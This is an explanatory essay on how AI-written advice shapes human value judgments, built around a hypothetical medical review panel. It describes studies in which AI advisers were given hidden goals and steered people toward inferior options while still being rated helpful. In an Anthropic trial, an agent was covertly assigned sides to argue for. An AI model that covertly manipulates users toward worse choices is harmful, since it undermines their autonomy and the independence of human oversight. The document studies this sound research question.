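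Some of her confidence still concerns facts. She may be sure that version A contributed to six harms and version B to two, which can be checked against the transcripts. She may also be sure that one harm matters more than 375 answers, but that is a value judgment the transcripts can't confirm. If she gives a single confidence rating for her whole decision, nobody can tell how much of it rests on each belief. The developer should ask for a separate rating for each belief and measure calibration only for the factual one.

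The feeling of having understood does carry over to value tradeoffs. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that people have trouble telling whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies whether or not the question has a right answer. A long explanation of why serious harm cannot be undone could make the member feel she has thought the tradeoff through, even if she has never asked herself how many answers she would give up to avoid one harm.

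Asking for that number would be a better test of whether she has weighed the options than asking how confident she is, but it would not show that her number is right. Experiments with moral advice have the same problem, because researchers can count how often people adopt an AI's view but not how often they were right to. Other checks, such as whether she gives the same answer next week, can only partly replace an accuracy score.

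The maze result is also harder to apply to value tradeoffs. When the AI chose a wrong exit, its route crossed a wall that anyone could see. If the page argues that avoiding four harms justifies losing 1,500 answers, a member who would give up only 200 answers to avoid each harm will disagree, but she can't point to an error that everyone would recognize. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings extend to decisions without a correct answer.

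It can still be reasonable for a panel member to decline to choose until she knows who was harmed and whether they recovered. In the film experiments, people almost never said "I don't know" once an AI answer was available. If a fluent page has the same effect on the panel, members may vote when they should ask for more information. The ballot should therefore include "I don't know enough to choose" alongside A and B, with space to say what is missing.

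## Do people weigh the tradeoff or adopt the AI's answer?

Deference means adopting the AI's position instead of reaching one's own. When a question has a right answer, researchers can measure deference by giving people bad advice and counting how many accept it, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with the mazes. That doesn't work for the medical panel, because nobody can say which version is wrong. But researchers can randomly choose which version the AI recommends. If readers weigh the tradeoff themselves, their verdicts shouldn't depend on which version it recommended.

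Suppose 200 people read the panel's page, which recommends A to half of them and B to the other half. In the first group 60 of 100 choose A, and in the second 80 of 100 choose B. So 70 percent of readers followed the AI, but half would have agreed with a coin by luck. As with wording, the effect is the gap between the two groups' support for A, which is 60 − 20 = 40 points. With groups of equal size, it is always

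effect of advice = 2 × (share who followed it) − 100%.

Assuming nobody picks an option just to defy the AI, 40 percent of these readers would have chosen whatever it recommended, and the rest would have made the same choice regardless of its recommendation.

The coin shows how much the AI influenced readers, but not how. A reader who follows the advice may have done so without weighing the tradeoff, or she may have read a good argument that hadn't occurred to her. Researchers also have to vary the argument to distinguish these two cases.

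### Moral advice with the argument removed

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports an online experiment from May 2023. Its 1,269 participants considered a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which would kill him. Before judging whether pushing him was right, they read ChatGPT's answer to a similar question, which advised either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. For some participants, the researchers deleted the argument and kept only the advice. They also told some that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor, which made eight groups.

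| Named source | Argument included | Approved of pushing when advised for it | Approved of pushing when advised against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Advice had a large effect in every row, and removing the argument did not reduce it. None of the differences between advice with and without an argument was statistically significant. A small experiment can miss a real effect, but a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that ChatGPT's argument added at most two or three points to the effect of its advice and may have reduced it. Participants did notice the argument. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one.

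For the medical panel, the sentence "I recommend version B" might therefore have as much influence alone as with a paragraph of reasons. If so, a developer couldn't make the page less influential by shortening the AI's reasoning while keeping the recommendation. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the developer kept the reasoning and removed the recommendation, because no group read an argument without advice.

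No group judged the case without advice, so it isn't clear how much each kind of advice moved people. Most people in earlier research disapproved of pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice in favor of pushing had more effect than the advice against it. The researchers also dropped anyone who later misremembered what the advice was or who gave it. This probably removed some people who had paid it little attention, and could make advice look more influential than it is. The case was hypothetical, and participants spent about five minutes on the task and earned $1.25.

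### Relief from a dilemma

Krügel and colleagues think people take moral advice because it helps end the distress of choosing between the two bad options in a dilemma. Any advice has this effect, and people then look for a reason to justify having followed it.

Their evidence for this last step comes from people who followed the advice. When the answer included an argument, these people rated it more plausible if they thought it came from ChatGPT (4.31) than if they thought the same answer came from a moral advisor (3.79). They rated ChatGPT lower on moral authority, at 2.79 compared with 3.19 for the moral advisor. The researchers infer that people who had followed ChatGPT couldn't justify doing so by its moral authority, so they told themselves that the advice was plausible.

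This is ingenious but indirect. People in 2023 may have expected less of a chatbot and been more impressed by the same paragraph. The ratings suggest that neither plausibility nor authority drove the verdicts, because a more plausible answer had no more influence and a source with less authority had about the same influence. They don't show that relief drove the verdicts, because the researchers never measured how distressed anyone was before or after the advice. Someone who copied the answer to finish the survey quickly would have produced similar data.

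### Fifty analysts and a coin

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes an October 2026 Anthropic trial that used the coin flip on a much longer task. Analysts went with their AI agent 86 percent of the time. The 50 analysts were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what caused what. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted the program to raise productivity by about 3 to 4 percent, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

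Along the way, the analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost.
- They could compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust statistically for other differences.
- They could estimate the effect on the farms that had enrolled or on the cooperative's full membership.
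- They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision and for the final recommendation, but the analysts didn't know this. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to treat the assigned side as its own view, bring it up at the right moment and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavorable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went against the assigned side.

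The analysts' agreement with the agent ranged from 81 percent on which farms to cover to 92 percent on how to measure productivity. The overall rate was 86 percent, which is an effect of 72 points by the formula above (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 83). This means that on roughly seven decisions in ten, an analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent favored.

Having an opinion beforehand only partly kept analysts from adopting the agent's view. In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. The analyst switched sides 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. One analyst had spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. After the agent wrote the code and argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

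### The final recommendation

The agent's effect on the last decision was smaller and less certain. 新智元 reports that 54 percent of analysts recommended expanding the program when the agent favored expansion, and 36 percent when it favored ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 points (p = 0.069). If the agent's leaning had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 7 percent of the time, so the trial doesn't settle whether it had one. Analysts also seemed more willing, by 23 points, to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favored it, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

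Most of the analysts had little left to decide by the time they made their recommendation. Suppose that the program leads farmers to buy more fertilizer. Yield per hectare might rise by 6 percent while yield per unit of cost rises by only 1 percent, so the program could pass the board's test on the first measure and fail it on the second. In the trial, each of the four decisions could move the estimate by several percentage points. In an exploratory analysis, which they had not committed to in advance, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the program knowing only which sides the coin had assigned on those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time.

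The medical page also depends on decisions someone at the developer has to make before the panel reads anything: whether a panic attack is a serious harm, whether to count harms per conversation or per answer, and whether to report teenagers separately. If an AI agent helps with those decisions, it could largely determine the panel's verdict without recommending a version. A test that varied only the final recommendation would miss most of this influence.

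### What the analysts said afterward

After the task, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. The analysts couldn't look back at their conversations with the agent, but 77 percent repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Fifteen percent mentioned the agent in at least one answer, and 52 percent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

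The evidence that the agent influenced the analysts is stronger than the evidence that they had no idea they were following it, which is how news reports interpreted these figures. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. An analyst asked why they measured yield per hectare would naturally argue for that measure, regardless of who thought of it first. And although 52 percent considered the recommendation more their own, nearly half did not.

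The figures do show that people's written reasons are an unreliable guide to what influenced their choices. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an older experiment, without any AI, in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their professional judgment.

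The analysts' confidence didn't show who had followed the agent, either. 新智元 reports that they rated their confidence in their recommendations from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 100 (they would stake their professional reputation on it). Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who had gone against it at least once averaged 73. If a member of the medical panel writes "serious harm cannot be undone" on her ballot and says she is 71 percent confident, the developer can't tell from the ballot whether she weighed the options carefully or copied the page.

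### How far the trial's results extend

The agent had instructions to take sides, unlike an ordinary assistant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, lists other limitations. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan publicly only after 17 participants had started. Late registration makes it easier to adjust a plan to fit early results, which matters for the borderline 17-point finding but can hardly explain a 72-point effect whose confidence interval starts at 60.

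More expertise might reduce deference, but the evidence is mixed. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably make the analysts less susceptible to the agent's influence. But a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those with more expertise were more likely to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work, though they finished less of the task. Expertise may help people notice invalid work. That would explain both results, because the Anthropic agent's suggestions, such as "use yield per hectare", were valid and gave an experienced analyst no error to find.

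Of the 50 analysts who used the agent, three made serious errors of method or coding, compared with six of the 11 who worked without AI. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90. But 新智元 reports that the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked, and we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the agent.

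An agent can easily reduce errors and increase deference at the same time. If it writes sound code, there will be fewer coding errors, and people who see this may also trust it on matters where soundness isn't the issue. An employer who checked only for errors would conclude that the agent was purely a benefit. KIberblick points out that a review for mistakes can't detect this kind of influence, because neither option is a mistake.

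### Advisers that promote the worse option

Both options for each decision in the Anthropic trial were reasonable. A 2026 experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in *PNAS*, tested what happens when the AI favors an option that is worse for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. The researchers gave each problem four options and designed one to be the best. The worse options included a subscription that was hard to get out of and, for emotional problems, avoidance or self-blame.

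Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again. Some had a neutral adviser. Others had an adviser with a secret goal. Under its instructions, it scored 100 points for moving the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and none for the best. A third group had an adviser with the same goal and a set of established influence techniques.

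Advisers with a secret goal multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. If 10 percent of people preferred an inferior option initially, five times the odds would bring that to about 36 percent, not 50. The observed shifts were as large as 38 percentage points for financial problems and 20 for emotional ones. Adding the influence techniques did not reliably increase the effect, so the secret goal alone was enough to make an ordinary-sounding adviser persuasive.

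Most participants still considered these advisers helpful. For financial problems, 86.8 percent called the adviser with a secret goal helpful, and 78.9 percent said the same of the adviser that also had the influence techniques, compared with 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser. Some participants said without prompting that the adviser might have had other motives. Still, a developer that asked its panel whether the AI's page was helpful could get a high score for a page that had led members away from their own values.

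The problems were hypothetical and participants only stated preferences, so the shifts might be smaller when people spend their own money. Unlike a one-page summary, the advisers also had each participant's personality profile and a long conversation in which to use it.

### Good reasons, relief or saved effort

People might adopt an AI's answer because it gives them good reasons, spares them a hard choice or saves them work. None of these explanations fits all the experiments, and each calls for a different remedy.

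The Anthropic trial provides the strongest case that people adopt an AI's answer for good reasons. The analysts were new to farming and may never have considered how costs affect productivity. The agent explained this honestly, and many remembered its arguments later. A careful person should change their mind when they hear a good argument. But the agent had good arguments for whichever side the coin assigned, and according to KIberblick it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other, so the analysts it convinced had usually heard only one side. In the trolley experiment, good reasons explain very little, since people followed advice just as often without them.

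People don't need to be escaping a painful moral choice to defer. The analysts followed the agent on how to weight farms, a choice few people would find painful. If relief were the main reason for deference, people should defer less on choices that cause no pain, but in the *PNAS* experiment, the largest shifts were smaller for emotional problems than for financial ones. That comparison is weak evidence, because people may find it easier to recognize self-blame as a bad idea than to spot a bad subscription. Relief may still contribute to deference on moral choices, and it could also contribute on professional ones if people worry about blame.

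Much of what the analysts did is consistent with saving effort. On 39 percent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked the agent about alternatives. Similarly, participants in the hiring-test study who delegated more to the AI completed more of the task but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. However, the trolley problem takes a minute to read and most people react to it immediately, so there was little effort to save. The analyst with the 40-minute plan had already done the work and could have kept the plan by typing one line, although arguing with the agent would have taken more effort.

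The order in which people hear things may also matter. In 77 percent of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a side. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal people hear influences their final choice. An analyst without a view needs no special motive to adopt the first one offered. Slovic's evidence that people construct preferences while answering questions suggests that anchoring is also likely on the medical panel, where few members will have already decided how many unanswered questions they would accept to prevent one serious harm. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because analysts who had already taken a side often switched.

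The developer could test why its own readers defer to the AI by changing one thing at a time. If they defer because the AI gives good reasons, deleting the argument should make them follow the advice less. If they defer for relief from the decision, they should follow the advice less when they can pass the decision to someone else without blame. If they defer to save effort, those who have already worked out their break-even rates should follow it less. A reader might defer for more than one reason, so several of these changes could have an effect.

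### When both options are defensible

Deferring to an AI may do little harm when either choice would have been reasonable. People often take advice from colleagues. A committee that can't decide between two good candidates may as well flip a coin, and following an AI's arbitrary choice is no worse. The analysts who used the agent also finished sooner.

This argument works when people are indifferent between the two versions. A sensible person could choose either, but most members of the medical panel will have values that favor one. For example, a member who equates a serious harm with 300 answers should choose A. If she votes for B because the AI recommended it, she votes against her own values, even though B is a defensible choice.

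Suppose six of the ten members would choose A by their own weighing and four would choose B. Suppose also that the AI recommends B, and that 72 percent of members would follow it whichever option it recommended, as in the trial. On average, 7.2 members would follow the AI and the other 2.8 would vote by their own views, about 1.7 for A and 1.1 for B. B would win by roughly eight votes to two, although most members' values favor A. If the AI recommended A instead, A would win by about nine to one. Either result would look like broad agreement. Nobody knows whether 72 percent is the right figure for such a panel, but even half as much deference would usually reverse a six-to-four majority.

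The developer asked people because it wanted to know how they would weigh answers against harms. If the panelists defer to the AI, their vote mostly reflects how the AI weighs them, which the developer could have learned by asking the AI directly. The vote then misleads anyone who relies on it later. KIberblick notes that organizations treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgment. A patient harmed by the chosen version, or a regulator investigating the harm, would assume that ten people had considered the tradeoff and accepted it.

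Deferring to the AI is easier to defend on questions of fact than on questions of value. A member may reasonably accept the AI's count of harms if the developer has checked its counts before, but those checks don't help her decide how many answers are worth one harm.

### Many people, one model

The coin flips in the Anthropic trial made the agent's influence measurable, but they also made it look less harmful than it might be in practice. Although each analyst deferred, the group had no systematic slant, because about as many agents favored yield per hectare as favored yield per unit of cost. Real users of one model don't get this balance. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

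Suppose 100 developers each have a panel choose between versions like A and B, and that without AI about half the panels would choose each. If all the panels use a model that favors B and defer to it at the trial's rate, 86 will choose B. An observer who didn't know about the model would see so many separate panels agree and conclude that B must be better.

Statisticians can express what the agreement is worth as a number of independent judgments:

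effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of panels and ρ is the correlation between any two of their verdicts. If each panel has a 72 percent chance of copying the model and otherwise decides independently, ρ is 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52. For someone who doesn't know which version the model favors, the 100 verdicts are then worth about as much as two independent ones. Adding another thousand panels would barely help. Someone who knew the model's preference and the rate of deference could correct for them, but that requires the kind of experiment that few organizations run.

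According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn that this false consensus could make reviews of AI safety less independent. If the medical assistant's developer, an outside auditor and a regulator all consult the same model, their approvals may reflect little more than that model's opinion.

Human analysts have biases too. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared AI agents with human research teams on a question about immigration. Teams opposed to immigration tended to choose different measures and sets of countries from teams that favored it, and their estimates differed in the direction their politics would predict. Two AI agents told to hold an anti-immigration view barely changed their estimates, which moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations on average. Replacing the human teams with these agents would remove some political bias, along with the disagreement that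 made it visible. That may be worthwhile when estimating the effect of immigration, if the agents' shared answer is accurate. For the medical panel, however, disagreement among people with different values is part of what the developer needs to know, and a shared model could hide it.

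## How can a value judgment be checked when there is no answer key?

Nobody can mark the medical panel's vote right or wrong, but the developer can look for signs that members reached it badly. Their verdicts might change with the wording of the page, with the AI that wrote the explanation, or from one week to the next. The verdicts might conflict with values that members stated earlier, or members might abandon them after learning more. Each of these signs suggests a standard for a good value judgment, but each standard misses some bad judgments.

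### The same verdict in different words

The easiest test, taken from the framing experiments, is to have a member judge the same tradeoff after reading each of two accurate descriptions of the harms. If she picks A after one and B after the other, the wording probably determined her choice.

A member can easily pass this test for bad reasons, though. A member who always picks the version with fewer harms, even if that version answers no questions, will give the same verdict under any wording. So will a member who copies the AI's recommendation. The test catches verdicts that depend on the wording, but passing it doesn't show that a member weighed the tradeoff.

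### The same verdict next week

People also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants attended up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. To keep people from recognizing the repeats, the researchers reordered the facts and sometimes switched which side of the screen each patient was on.

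The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to repeated cases 6 to 20 percent of the time on average. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and more often when the facts were evenly split.

The researchers scored stability as

stability = times the person gave their more common answer / times they saw the case.

Someone who sees a case ten times and picks the same patient eight times scores 80 percent. Someone who flipped a coin each time would average about 62 percent, because one side usually comes up more often in ten flips. A developer who repeats a question only a few times could therefore mistake guessing for a weak preference.

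Not every switch is worrying. A panel member who thinks a serious harm is as bad as 380 unanswered questions is almost indifferent between A and B, so she may well choose differently next week, and by her own values the change hardly matters. If a member switches even though she thinks a serious harm is as bad as 5,000 unanswered questions, something has gone wrong or she has changed her mind.

The main difficulty with using stability as a standard is that changing one's mind can be a good thing. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention, but a record of choices doesn't show why a person changed. In their data, some people seemed to switch at random, while others relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. People who drew on more of the facts gave less stable answers, so a developer who selected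 only the most stable raters might keep people who ignored most of what they read.

Reflection may make answers more stable without that drawback. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites consumer research in which prompting people to think about tradeoffs made their stated preferences more stable.

### A choice that fits the person's values

Doctors have faced a version of the panel's problem for decades. *The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal testing, explains that some medical choices have no correct answer. One patient may accept a risky operation for a chance at a longer life, and another with the same illness may not. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for such choices, with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out which of these matter most to them.

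The latest review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It compares decision aids with usual care, using 209 randomized trials that covered 71 decisions and 107,698 participants.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 | High |
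| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 58 | High |
| Conflict from being unsure of one's values | 7.9 points lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Choice that fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Regret | No clear difference | 22 | High |

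If 30 in 100 patients made a choice that fit their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 would raise that to about 52. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.44 to 2.13, or 43 to 64 patients in 100.

These results are encouraging for the panel. Written explanations can teach people the facts, make them less passive, and probably help them act on their own values. By contrast, the analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly went along with their agent, which had instructions to argue for a side rather than to clarify the reader's values, as decision aids try to do.

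Usual care sometimes meant general information or nothing, so the trials don't show that a decision aid beats a good explanation of another kind. Thirty-four of the trials had a high risk of bias on at least one measure. The reviewers also stopped searching in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so their results may not hold when a language model writes the aid. Even for human-written aids, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) considered the effects unclear and the results for brochures, phone calls and websites inconsistent, so they undertook a new review for cancer patients, *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction*.

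The developer could apply the standard to the panel by asking each member for her break-even rate before she reads the page. If she says 300 answers per harm and then votes for B, her vote conflicts with her stated values. The wording test could miss this mistake, and so could a repeat vote a week later if she copied the AI both times.

However, a mismatch doesn't show whether her rate or her vote is wrong. She may have said 300 without much thought, since people often form such preferences on the spot, and then learned from the page that the harms were permanent. If the developer asks for her rate only after she has voted, she may adjust it to match her vote. Asking both before and after would at least show whether her values or her choice had changed.

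The stakes may also matter, since a person who imagines an illness may state her values more casually than one who has it. *Clarifying Values*, a 2021 review of exercises that help patients work out their values, covered 43 trials. Patients in 22 of them faced a real decision, and 18 used hypothetical decisions.

### Regret

Regret may be a weak test of a value judgment, even though it lets the person who lives with a decision judge it. In the Cochrane review's trials, patients who used decision aids made choices more in line with their values, but their regret was only 1.23 points lower than other patients', with a confidence interval from 3.05 points lower to 0.59 points higher.

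One explanation is that regret depends heavily on luck. A patient who chose surgery for excellent reasons may regret it if she gets an infection, while one who chose carelessly may recover and have no regrets. Patients also can't see how the other option would have turned out. Another possibility is that matching a choice to stated values helps patients less than researchers assume.

Regret would work even less well as a check on the medical panel, whose members don't suffer the consequences themselves. They would hear about the harms caused by the version they chose, but not about the harms they had prevented. Harmed patients could say whether they thought the risk was reasonable, but they too would know how it had turned out.

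### Measuring what an explanation is worth

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose judging an explanation by how much it improves people's decisions. Their method requires a list of possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff function that gives the value of each action in each state.

Suppose the panel knows that version A answers 1,500 more questions than version B, but not whether it contributes to two more serious harms or six, which are equally likely. Suppose also that everyone agrees one harm is as bad as 375 unanswered questions. With two extra harms, A is better than B by 750 answers (1,500 − 2 × 375). With six, it is worse by 750. The researchers would calculate three things:

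- The best possible gain. A panel with no further information gains nothing on average by picking A over B. An ideal reader who learned the number of harms would pick A in the first case and B in the second, for an average gain of 375 answers.
- The gain that people don't already capture. If members without an explanation choose correctly 60 percent of the time in each case, they average 75 answers, which leaves 300 to gain.
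- The gain observed. If members with the explanation choose correctly 80 percent of the time, they average 225 answers. The explanation has added 150, half of what was available.

The second figure can prevent a wasted experiment. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed two earlier studies. In one, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews unaided, so explanations had room to help, and accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Even highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, which suggests that much of the benefit didn't come from the explanations' content. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained little that they hadn't already noticed, and accuracy changed by 2 points at most.

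Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has all the underlying data and the AI's prediction, because the explanation is calculated from them. The panel needs its page only because its members can't absorb 10,000 conversations.

The difficulty with a value tradeoff is the payoff function, because the panel disagrees about the rate of 375 answers per harm that the example assumed. Learning the number of extra harms has value only if the rate is between 250 and 750. At a rate of 200, A is better whether there are two extra harms or six, and at 1,000, B is better in both cases. Two researchers could agree on every fact about the page and still disagree about whether it helped, because one of them cares more about harm.

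Guo and colleagues offer a partial solution. When the payoffs are in doubt, researchers can check whether one explanation is at least as informative as another under every possible payoff function. For example, a page that gives all the harm counts and patients' ages is at least as informative as a page that gives only the counts. But the test can't rank a page that gives ages against one that gives recovery times, because a reader who cares most about children will prefer the first and a reader who cares most about permanent injury will prefer the second. The method also compares what an ideal reader could learn from each page, and a real reader may learn less from the longer one.

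Another option is to use each member's own rate as her payoff function. The developer would then measure whether the page helped her serve the values she stated. This is the standard used for decision aids, except that her rate puts a number on the tradeoff. It has the same weakness as that standard, because she may have made up the rate when asked.

### The verdict after a weekend of discussion

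The developer could compare people's first answers with what they decide once they know more, instead of taking the first answers as the standard. Political scientists do this with deliberative polling. According to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, conventional polls capture surface impressions, because ordinary citizens have little reason to confront tradeoffs or study an issue. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample, sends its members balanced briefing materials and brings them together for a weekend. They discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then retake the survey.

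*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes one such event, in which 523 American voters met in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss five national issues. A control group of 844 only took the surveys. Republicans and Democrats began at opposite extremes on 26 proposals, and by the end they had moved significantly closer together on 20 of them. Some shifts were as large as 40 percentage points, while the control group hardly changed.

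AI can now run some of the discussion. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, 962 people discussed climate and energy by video in 104 small groups. An automated moderator managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and stepped in when someone was rude. Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions and rated the automated moderator at least as highly as people had rated human moderators.

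Deliberative pollsters treat the result as an estimate of what the whole public would think under good conditions. The medical developer could use it the same way. It would have a sample of readers vote after seeing only the AI's page, then vote again after a weekend of reading the transcripts and talking with doctors who disagree and patients whom version B turned away. If support for A fell from 65 to 40 percent, the page probably failed to convey something that mattered to the readers.

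But people may not keep their considered views. Ten months after the Dallas weekend, participants had moved most of the way back toward their original positions, and the effect on their policy views seemed to have disappeared when they were compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't undermine the method, because a deliberative poll is meant to show what people think while the facts and arguments are fresh. Afterward, they say, people forget, return to their usual news sources and hear one-sided accounts.

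That is a good reply if people reverted because they forgot what they had learned. But if they had gone along with a friendly group and later recovered their own opinions, their later views better reflect what they think. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right. The weekend did have some lasting effect, since a year later the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in voting intentions was 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 in the control group.

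The standard also depends on the briefing. In the Dallas experiment, a committee whose members held differing views checked the materials for balance and accuracy. If the medical developer had the same AI write both the page and the briefing, both might omit the same fact, and the verdict could survive the weekend only because participants never learned it.

### The same verdict from independent explainers

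To guard against this, the developer could have several AIs read the conversations separately and write a page each, then show each page to a different group of readers. Suppose support for A is 62, 60 and 58 percent among readers of the first three pages and 35 percent among readers of the fourth. The developer should find out what the fourth page contains. If it is the only one that includes the fact that the four extra harms happened to teenagers, it is the best page, and averaging the four results would hide how much its readers differed from the others.

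Agreement among the AIs is harder to interpret, because they may all leave out the same thing. If each of the four has a 50 percent chance of leaving out the teenagers and the omissions are independent, all four will leave them out only about 6 percent of the time. If they learned from similar data to make the same sort of omission, the figure could be close to 50 percent. Using models from different companies may help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. An explanation from a person who has read the eight harmful conversations might be more independent of the other four than one from a fifth AI.

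### Reflection as the standard

All these tests compare one limited judgment with another. Many philosophers and AI researchers would prefer to use the judgment a person would reach with all the relevant facts and unlimited time to think. This is the reflective equilibrium that Irving and Askell hoped to approach. Nobody can observe this ideal judgment, but a deliberative poll could count as a rough approximation, and AI might bring people closer to it by finding facts and arguments.

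Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, objects that this help could corrupt the values it is supposed to clarify. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. They developed in a narrow range of situations, and outside it people's value judgments may be almost random. An AI that searches for whatever people find most convincing could find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even if it is sincerely trying to help and people have asked it to.

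For example, an AI might persuade a panel member that leaving a question unanswered never really hurts anyone. She might reflect on this claim for a month with the AI's help, endorse it, give the same verdict however the case is worded, and never regret that verdict. She would pass nearly every test in this section, because the tests compare her judgments with each other and the AI's argument has changed all of them.

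Dai also worries about people who deliberately use AI to manipulate others. Manipulators can easily measure their success by whether the target changes her mind, but defenders have no comparable measure because they would first have to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes richer ways to represent human values in AI, lists the same problem among its open questions.

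One reply is that people can reason slowly and explicitly as well as by intuition. When an argument leads somewhere that feels wrong, they can take the conflict as a warning to be careful, and explicit reasoning has worked well in circumstances very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai accepts that this offers some protection. But intuition and argument can both be wrong in the same direction, or one can override the other, as happens in cults and conspiracy theories. This defense usually works against human persuaders, but it may fail against much more capable ones.

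Others reply that the standard always assumed suitable conditions for reflection. The idealized person could choose which arguments to hear, whom to talk to and when to stop, and could exclude persuasive AIs entirely. On this reading, reflection can still define a good judgment, but that is little help to the developer, who has to test real people who may already have talked to an AI.

A third answer is to build AIs that are good at philosophy. Dai thinks this is necessary, and *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists it among the problems he has tried to make others see. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about achieving it. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he gives about 60 percent odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He favors a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several AIs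 to reason in different ways, find out which do best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust those AIs on questions whose answers can't be checked. If very different AIs agreed, he would count that as evidence that they were right.

The plan assumes that whatever makes an AI good at forecasting or mathematics also makes it good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this could be false. Careful reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent, and if the starting intuitions are wrong, the conclusions can stay wrong. Similarly, Althaus argues in *David Althaus's Shortform* that people's malevolent or fanatical values might survive even long, well-informed reflection, since a fanatic may regard giving up his beliefs as the greatest possible evil.

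### Can a value judgment be mistaken?

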